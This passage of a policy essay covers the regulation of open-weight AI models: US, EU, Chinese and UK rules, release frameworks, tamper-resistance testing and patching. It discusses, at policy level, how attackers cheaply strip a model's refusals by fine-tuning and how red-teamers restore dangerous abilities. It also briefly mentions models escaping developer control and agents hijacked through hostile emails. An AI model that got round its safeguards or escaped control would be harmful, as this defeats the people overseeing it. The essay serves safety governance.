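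SB 1047 addressed those copies through a separate duty, which would have required developers to take reasonable care before release to prevent the model and its modified versions from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A fine-tuned version would have counted as a new model only if the modifier used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Below that threshold, it would have remained a derivative of the original, so the original developer would have had to account for cheap removal of its safeguards. The AI Act sets a similarly high threshold for making modifiers responsible, but SB 1047 was clearer that the original developer had to plan for what modifiers below the threshold might do.

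### The federal exemption for open models

At the federal level, NIST drafted voluntary guidance on managing misuse risk, AI 800-1. The first draft, from 2024, covered only deliberate misuse, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks or sexual abuse imagery. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) argued that this scope was too narrow and could lead developers to manage even misuse badly. The scope also leaves out companies that accidentally weaken the safeguards of their open-weight models.

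The Trump administration has since set up a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release, following an executive order in June 2026, but the programme leaves out models with open weights. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would submit them for testing. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, also described an exemption for open models. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the framework excludes Chinese open models too (*China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, The Straits Times). All three reports date from early August, when the government had not published the framework.

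The exemption gets priorities backwards if the purpose is to find dangers while someone can still fix them. Testing before release matters more for open weights because the developer can't recall them.

The administration has some arguments for its approach. The most capable closed models are ahead of open ones, so testing them first shows early what open models will soon be able to do. Government evaluators can also download open weights and test them without anyone's permission. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, warned that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. But testing after publication can only help defenders prepare. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, so earlier testing of an open model is possible.

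### What a power to halt a model could do

Several proposals in Congress would go further than voluntary tests. One is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a larger draft from June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to undergo independent audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

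The FRONTIER Act kept the main ideas. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) says the act would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. The act would also let the government halt deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

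The bill's future is uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses in November, and the bill will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require companies to design advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of unsafe ones, though companies could challenge a block in court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. The bill's effect on open-weight models would depend largely on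 whether the design duty covers what a model can do after someone removes its safeguards.

Anthropic has circulated a third proposal, a draft that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other part of the government could suspend a model.

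That standard suits a hosted model, which the developer can switch off when a threat becomes imminent, better than it suits open weights. With open weights, a threat may only become imminent after someone has downloaded the model, altered it and started using it. A judge could then order the developer to stop distributing the weights, and perhaps order American companies to stop hosting them, but the person using the altered copy could carry on. To protect people from open weights, a halt power has to let officials act before publication, based on evidence about what an altered copy could do.

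Hosted models are much easier to halt than open-weight ones, as a government action against two Anthropic models shows. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the models returned with extra limits to address the government's concerns.

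The order was blunt, since it cut off American customers as well as foreign ones. But it worked, and everyone could use the models again once the dispute was over. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, obeying the same order would not have taken any downloaded copies out of use, and people with the old versions would not have received the new safeguards.

### Export controls and free speech

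Export controls have a similar limit. A government can stop a company from sending unpublished weights abroad, but it has little left to control once anyone can download them. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if governments apply them at the right points. One possible point is the hardware needed to run the largest models, because officials can trace a shipment of processors more easily than a copied file.

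Another problem is that the First Amendment may protect the publication of weights in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should have free-speech protections regardless. When officials license speech, American courts have generally required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge.

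Officials can control open weights most effectively by blocking their publication, but courts are most suspicious of the government when it stops people from publishing. A duty to test and disclose would be easier to defend in court, but a developer could still release a model after a bad result.

### China's draft licences and the UK's missing statute

China is considering direct controls on the export of model weights. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a list of restricted exports. Exporters would need a licence for the weights of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance or use. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3, and none above the computing threshold.

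Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a state media report, says one of the ministry's reasons for the proposed export controls was concern that technologies which can write and modify malicious code might reach terrorists or other hostile groups. But the draft would not cover technology that is already public, and exports connected with open-source development could get automatic licences, which let them go ahead once the exporter registers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) also reports these exceptions.

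With automatic licensing, the rules might do little more than give the government notice of what companies plan to publish. That could still be useful, because officials would learn about a release while they could still stop it. But the published criteria concern a model's size, performance and use, so tamper-resistant safeguards don't make a model easier or harder to license.

The draft also gives companies a reason to publish early because, as ChinaTalk points out, the final rules wouldn't cover weights already released. Rushing would be bad for safety, since it would leave less time to test models that can't be withdrawn. Companies already have to register covered exports while the rules are in draft. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) gives 15 November as the end of the public consultation.

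China's existing rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say the rules focus on areas such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, is more relevant to modified models. It warns that flaws in a foundation model can pass to the models people build from it, but it is not binding.

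The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues expected a bill that year, but the government's update on AI policy in September 2026 listed none. The UK AI Security Institute can test models and publish advice, as it has done for open weights, but it can't order a developer to delay a release.

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, included an offence of possessing, making or distributing an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images. Unlike a recall, a criminal offence can reach someone who runs a private copy, if the police find them. This approach would be hard to extend to general-purpose models, because people also have legitimate uses for models that don't refuse requests.

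### Who is left responsible

The table shows where each set of rules puts responsibility, and which failures it leaves without anyone who has to act.

| Rules | Who has to act | What they leave to nobody |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of systemic-risk models, before and after release | Private copies after a recall; cheap removal of safeguards by people below the computing test |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of commercial products, including for missing updates they control | Updates that owners ignore; free models supplied non-commercially |
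| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, mainly through plans and reports | Proof that safeguards last; recall of released weights |
| US federal testing framework | Makers of the most capable closed models, voluntarily | Review of open weights before release |
| China's draft export rules | Exporters of covered weights that aren't yet public | Weights already public; tamper resistance |
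| United Kingdom | Nobody under a frontier AI statute | Most duties specific to open weights |

Almost none of the rows cover someone who strips a model's refusals and uploads the result. That person has usually done too little work to become a provider in the EU or a frontier developer in California. If someone else uses the copy to commit a crime, ordinary criminal law applies to the crime, but the uploader may have broken no AI law, even though thousands of people can now skip the only difficult step.

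Nobody has a general legal duty to install a safety patch. A business that serves the public has good reasons to install one, including possible liability to its customers. But a private user can keep running a faulty model indefinitely, and the developer has usually met its legal obligations once it has published a correction.

Because of these gaps, safety depends mostly on the original developer's decision to publish. The AI Act comes closest to regulating that decision. It requires providers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks, and signatories to the Code are expected to plan for fine-tuning attacks. But neither text specifies what evidence would show that a safeguard is durable enough, so a developer and the AI Office could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the release was lawful.

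## What an assurance standard would have to require

A standard could fill the gap that the AI Act and the Code of Practice leave, by setting out the evidence a developer needs before anyone relies on a safeguard. Few developers publish such evidence now. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They looked for four evaluation practices that they consider proportionate to the risks of open weights, and found all four for one family and none for most. Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. Only OpenAI reported tests of a tampered model, in its documents for gpt-oss. None of the developers mentioned training for tamper resistance or a staged release, though they may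 have done more than they wrote down.

The disputes over testing, release and law suggest six requirements for a safety claim about open weights:

1. The claim states the harm, the attacker, the attacker's effort and how long the claim holds.
2. If the harm is severe, the developer bases the release decision on tests of the modified model.
3. Independent testers get full access to the model.
4. The pass mark leaves a margin for cheaper attacks and better tools later.
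5. The safeguard survives ordinary changes, such as compression and harmless fine-tuning.
6. The developer states in advance which findings would end the claim.

### What a claim covers and when it ends

If a safety claim doesn't specify both the attacker and the effort, no test can refute it, because the developer can always reply that the testers tried too hard. METR (2025) reviewed the methods behind OpenAI's gpt-oss study and asked for clearer assumptions about the computing power, expertise and data of poorly resourced attackers. OpenAI's paper defines its attacker, but METR noted that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for rating a model High, and asked for some, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. Without them, outsiders can't check whether the published scores justify the decision.

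If the standard let developers choose which attacker their safeguards must withstand, a developer could meet it with a true but useless claim, such as that the model's refusals withstand a novice with $50 and one afternoon. The standard should therefore set a minimum attacker skill and budget for each severe harm. For biological weapons, safeguards should have to withstand a skilled and well-funded team, because such a team can pass an altered model to people who couldn't have made it themselves.

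The period a safety claim covers is harder to set, because people keep copies of the model for years while attacks improve. The standard therefore needs to state a condition that ends the claim, such as an outside team restoring the dangerous ability for less than the stated budget.

Ending a safety claim would let hosts know to add controls and businesses know to repeat their tests, even though it wouldn't recall any copies of the model. A regulator could stop treating the model as a harmless baseline for the next release, and the developer couldn't go on citing a result that no longer held.

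### Testing the model that other people can make

One capable attacker with a modified copy is enough to cause severe harm, so tests of the original model don't measure that risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, so the requirement can be looser for casual misuse.

Critics of restrictions think such tests would hold back one developer without containing the capability. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that restricting a particular model doesn't contain its capability in general, and says that the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight alternatives.

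Arguments from marginal risk depend on whether an equally capable model is already free to download, which the developer can learn only by testing. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that companies should be required to reduce risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish weights. Under such a rule, unlike a host, a developer that publishes weights could not count monitoring towards reaching those levels.

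### Independent testers with full access

Developers gain from releasing their models, so they shouldn't be the only judges of the test results. Outside testers need the weights because, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, they can't assess the risks of modifying a model by testing only its inputs and outputs. They also need to know what the developer removed from the training data, or they may spend their budget training the model on material it has already learned.

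The testers' incentives also matter. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer hires people with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them large sums for succeeding, and makes sure they hold no shares in the company. A standard should also protect testers from legal threats. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection to researchers, and that some hinder good-faith safety tests with legal terms or technical obstacles.

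Public scrutiny, which Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories of the open-weights letter favour, can't replace testing before release. It will probably find problems that a small team misses, but it finds them after copies of the model have spread.

Giving testers full access could also let someone steal the weights before the developer has decided to publish them. This matters most if the model then fails the test and has to stay closed. To reduce this risk, testers could work on secure machines that the developer or a public institute controls.

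### A margin for cheaper attacks

Attacks get cheaper, and a released model can't get stronger to compensate. Suppose the cost of defeating a safeguard halves every $h$ years. If the attack should still cost at least $B$ after $t$ years, then on release day it has to cost at least

$$C_0 = B \times 2^{t/h}$$

A claim that a fix will hold for three years against an attacker with $100,000 requires the attack to cost $800,000 at the start if costs halve every year, and $6.4 million if they halve every six months. Both rates are invented, but they show how strongly the required margin depends on how fast costs fall, which nobody has measured well.

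Developers can fairly complain that regulators might choose a margin large enough to block almost any release. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. For now, the best a standard can do is require developers to publish the margin and the reasoning behind it, and revise the required margin as outside teams report what their attacks cost.

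### Safeguards and ordinary changes

Many people run compressed copies of a model, which store the weights less precisely to fit on cheaper hardware. Compression, like harmless fine-tuning, can accidentally weaken safeguards, so a claim about the original model may not hold for the copies people use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists retesting after modification as one of the measures against safeguard removal.

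No developer can test every change a user might make, so a standard could specify a short list, such as two common levels of compression, fine-tuning on three kinds of harmless data, and one combination of the two. The developer's safety claim would then cover only those changes. A business that changed the model in another way would have to test its own version, and the developer could make this easier by publishing the test questions and the original scores.

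### Post-release fixes and the software comparison

A standard for open-weight models could borrow most of the practices that software companies have long used to repair products customers already have. When someone reports a flaw, the vendor confirms it, prepares a patch and publishes an advisory listing the affected versions. The vendor also signs the patch digitally, so that a customer's computer can check where it came from, and states how long it will keep supplying patches.

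| Requirement | Reason | Difficulty with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable versions | Users need to know whether an advisory applies to their copy | Any change to a copy alters its identifying code, though the fault may remain |
| Signed patches | An attacker could publish a fake patch that weakens safeguards | A signature shows who made a patch, not whether it works |
| Public advisory | Deployers can't act on a fault they haven't heard of | Attackers read it too, and unpatched copies stay vulnerable |
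| Support period | A business needs to know how long fixes will continue | A volunteer or small company may be unable to promise years of work |
| Retesting | A patch can fail on a fine-tuned copy or make it refuse harmless requests | There are too many modified versions to test them all |
| Measured uptake | A patch does nothing where nobody installs it | Private copies don't report which version they are |

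University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* advises staff to verify a model's publisher and compare checksums before using the model. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, can identify only exact copies. Researchers can sometimes infer which original a modified model came from, but Casper and colleagues say that doing this for a whole platform such as Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons. They add that compression, fine-tuning and merging can make current watermarks undetectable.

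Future AI security standards could include these requirements. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* is intended to support such standards, which could inform assurance and certification programmes.

More basically, the comparison with software fails because users have different incentives. Software users usually want the patch, because the flaw exposes their own machines to attack. Someone who misuses a model benefits from the flaw, and the victim is someone else, who has no copy to patch. Patching 95 per cent of computers protects about 95 per cent of their owners, but an attacker can still misuse a dangerous model if 5 per cent of its copies are unpatched.

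Attackers can learn about a weakness from a published advisory, whether it concerns software or an open-weight model. Software users can close the weakness by updating, so the danger falls as they do. But when a model helps with weapons, attackers learn from the advisory which old version to keep.

The comparison with software patching works much better for agent hijacking. A company whose AI agent reads hostile emails is the likely victim, so it has the same reason to install a patch as any software customer. A standard should accept patches as evidence for claims about hijacking, and about bad advice or bias in ordinary use, but not for claims about misuse by people who want harmful output.

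### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to write release rules for open weights. It sets out a process for models at or near the frontier. Its authors work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise that specialises in AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models and publishes open weights itself. The framework is a companion to a more general one from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab.

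The general framework defines "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings) for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Tse and colleagues adopt these lines and use four dimensions to decide how much margin an open release needs.

| Dimension | What it covers | How open weights change it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what rules and oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, and the developer can't enforce limits |
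| Threat source | Attackers, human error and faults in the model itself | More people can alter the model and share the result |
| Enabling capability | Abilities that make a harm possible, especially those an attacker would otherwise lack | The relevant ability is what a well-resourced attacker could extract by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well a society withstands and recovers from harm | Defenders can use the weights too, but they have to adapt faster than attackers |

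A release crosses the threshold when the environment, threats and capability together create more risk than society can absorb. Developers are supposed to judge these three factors together instead of setting a separate test for each.

The framework groups possible attackers by their resources. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and don't change the weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can fully retrain it and build agents around it, and the best-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to a model developer's. Tse and colleagues stress that these groups interact, since a professional team can publish an unsafe version that ordinary users then download.

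For this reason, they argue for more conservative triggers. A host's safeguards and access limits reduce some of the risk from a dangerous ability, but an open release has no such protection after publication. They would therefore set the threshold for an open-weight model at a lower level of as-released capability than for a hosted one. They also think community work to find threats might allow higher thresholds over time.

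This argument is sound if the developer has only tested the model as released. But developers following the framework also measure what an attacker could extract from the weights. Applying the lower trigger to that result would count the removal of safeguards twice. Some extra caution would still make sense, because nobody can monitor or withdraw the copies, but a standard should specify which score the trigger applies to.

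Societal resilience is also hard to use in a release decision. Under the framework, the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, but published weights are available in both. A developer would presumably have to consider the least prepared country that the harm could reach.

Before release, developers should filter hazardous training data, estimate the safety gap while planning the model's size, and simulate a wide range of tampering. They should also allow full-access audits and compare the model with existing tools. They should repeat the affected tests if the training data, later training, architecture, tools or release method changes materially.

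The results place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer must restrict or stage the release, and in the red zone, it must suspend the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework can only call for a response from hosts and others in the wider ecosystem.

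Z.AI, for example, staged its August release of GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first gave the model to vetted security partners in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through its API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Developers should publish detailed documentation with the weights. After release, the framework relies on indirect monitoring, such as watching for abuse of similar hosted models, checking altered copies on public sites and sharing warnings of incidents. It also relies on distribution platforms and deployers to check customers' identities and monitor use. It recommends watermarks and other tracing methods, which help with investigations, although a determined person can defeat them.

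Tse and colleagues acknowledge that corrections are weak, writing that "open-weight updates only work if downstream developers voluntarily adopt them". But the framework doesn't require developers to sign patches, promise a support period or measure uptake. It also sets no minimum attacker budget, numerical margin or pass mark for durability, and doesn't assign an outside body to decide which zone a model belongs in. It is a good guide for developers who want to be careful, but a careless developer could follow its steps and still put its own model in the green zone.

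### Checklists, tiers and safety cases

The UK AI Security Institute has written an example checklist for summarising how a developer managed the risks of an open-weight release. A shared set of questions makes releases easier to compare and gaps easier to notice. But summarising a strategy is much easier than showing that it works. A developer could honestly report that it tested a modified model without saying how good the testers were, so the checklist would not be enough without the six requirements.

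Tiered release gives a developer more options than publishing or withholding a model. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes that most models stay fully open, while models above a safety threshold go only to vetted researchers. It points to medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which already give sensitive data only to approved users. A sandbox, where researchers work with a model without receiving its weights, would be stricter. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, from 2024, describes a similar regime that would determine who may run, fine-tune or build products on a model.

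The difference between a vetted download and a sandbox matters for severe harms, because every recipient of the weights could leak them. If 200 researchers each had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the model, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one leak would be

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63$$

These figures are only illustrative, but vetting would have to be extremely reliable to offset the number of recipients. A standard should therefore treat a widely shared download as a likely public release, and keep the most dangerous models in sandboxes. Özcan and colleagues accept that sandboxes need continuing funding, monitoring and infrastructure, and that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

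A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes between the argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability (an inability case) and the argument that safeguards stop people from using a dangerous ability it has (a control case).

Clymer and colleagues' published example is a control case for a hosted assistant, and its mathematics shows what changes when a developer publishes the weights. Let $r$ be the number of harmful requests an attacker gets answered, $Q$ the number per day they would make of an unprotected model, and $E(r)$ the extra time they need to get past the safeguards. Then

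$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the attacker's chances of success after a given time, without and with safeguards. In this model, safeguards work by delaying the attacker, and some attackers give up before they finish.

Suppose an attacker's project needs 300 answers from a model and gets three a day, so it takes 100 days with an unprotected model. If a host's safeguards add two hours of work per answer, the delay is 600 hours, or 75 eight-hour days, and the project takes 175 days. With open weights, the attacker has to remove the safeguards only once. If that takes eight hours, the project takes 101 days. If someone else has already uploaded a copy without the safeguards, it takes 100.

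The example also assumes that the host can respond. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after someone found a general way around the safeguards, so one month was enough for the host to act. Their case also depends on the safeguards staying in place, and part of the evidence is that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That assumption is reasonable for a hosted model but false once the weights are public. For severe harms, then, a developer that publishes weights will usually need an inability case that still holds after the model is retrained.

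### One release and three claims

In an example with invented figures, a developer wants to publish a model with 30 billion parameters. The standard uses a biological capability test scored from 0 to 100, where 50 indicates dangerous capability. It sets the pass mark at 40 to leave a margin, and assumes an attacker with $100,000 for computing, data and expert labour.

The developer first claims that refusal training stops the model from helping people make bioweapons. The unmodified model refuses 99 per cent of hazardous test requests. Independent testers then remove the refusals in an afternoon, and the altered model scores 57. The refusal rate therefore supports the claim only for people who use the model as released, not for an attacker who can modify it. Under the standard, the developer can't publish these weights, but it can offer the model through its own service with other safeguards.

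The developer trains a second model after filtering hazardous biology out of the data. With its refusals removed, this model scores 22. The testers spend the full $100,000 trying to restore the missing knowledge and reach 34. When they also supply scientific papers in the prompt, the score rises to 38. Compressing the model and fine-tuning it on harmless data make no difference. These results support the claim that the model stays below the danger level against an attacker with that budget, and the developer publishes the weights. Published studies of filtering used far cheaper attacks, so nobody knows whether a real filter would do this well.

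Five months later, users report dangerous answers to questions about medication. The developer finds such errors in 8 per cent of answers and issues a signed patch that cuts the rate to 2 per cent. Hosts that handle 70 per cent of all requests install it. If the remaining copies are unpatched and get similar questions, the overall rate is

$$0.70 \times 2\% + 0.30 \times 8\% = 3.8\%$$

The developer also tries the patch on ten popular fine-tuned versions. It works on seven, but it makes the other three refuse harmless questions. The claim should cover the original model and those seven versions.

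| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| 99% refusal rate on the unmodified first model | People who run that model unchanged will usually get a refusal | An attacker can't get help with bioweapons |
| Score of 57 after testers removed the refusals | None; it counts against publishing the first model's weights | The first model is safe to publish |
| Score of 38 after filtering, retraining and supplied papers | The second model stays below 50 against an attacker with $100,000 | The second model is safe against any attacker, or for ever |
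| Errors fall from 8% to 2% with the patch | People who use patched copies get less dangerous advice about medication | All users are safer, or misuse is harder |
| Hosts of 70% of requests installed the patch | The average error rate is about 3.8% | People who run private copies have the patch |

In month 14, a university team publishes a better retraining method and reaches a score of 46 for $60,000. The developer had said that any score above 40 within the budget would end its claim about biological capability, so it withdraws the claim. It also stops distributing the weights and warns hosts, which add identity checks and filters for biology requests. These measures don't affect private copies. But 46 is still below 50, so the margin has given governments and suppliers of biological materials some time to prepare. The claim about medication still stands because it rests on separate evidence.

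### Cost and fairness

A full set of these tests would be too expensive for a university group or a small company that wants to publish a modest model. It would also waste money if the model were nowhere near dangerous capability. If only the largest companies could afford to comply, a safety standard would concentrate control of AI among them.

*The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that evaluations should give meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. A regulator should choose the less burdensome of two equally effective tests, but it can do so only if someone has compared them. Mougán and colleagues therefore want researchers who develop evaluations to document how theirs compare with others in effectiveness and burden.

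Qualified testers are probably scarcer than money. A biological worst-case test needs people who can fine-tune a large model and people who can tell whether its laboratory advice would work. If a full test took five specialists two months in each of three fields, each model family would require 30 person-months. Testing all 37 families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed would take 1,110 person-months, or about 69 people working full-time for the 16 months the review covers. If a quick screening test showed that only five families needed the full test, nine or ten people could do those tests in the same period.

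Strict duties should therefore apply only to models near dangerous capability. Every developer of a general-purpose model could run an inexpensive screening test with the refusals removed, and only those whose models scored close to the threshold would need independent testers, a formal margin and a safety case. Tse and colleagues recommend something similar, with the most intensive checks for models that exceed the closed frontier and simplified evaluation for those well below it. For severe harms, however, the screening threshold should refer to a fixed level of capability, because the frontier keeps moving and a model could fall well behind it and still be dangerous.

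Company size is also a poor reference point, because a small company can release a dangerous model by fine-tuning someone else's, and a large company's model may be harmless if all it does is translate menus. If a small developer's model comes close to the threshold, the public has as much interest in a good test as it would for a large developer's model, so governments or a levy on large developers could pay for it. Public institutes could also share results across borders. According to the UK AI Security Institute, an international network for AI measurement and evaluation met in Seoul to continue outlining best practice.

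A weak screening test could miss a dangerous model. Testers could reduce this risk by fully testing a random sample of the models that pass. People who fine-tune an open model for ordinary work would need only the routine checks for their own product, unless they added hazardous material or deliberately removed the model's safeguards.
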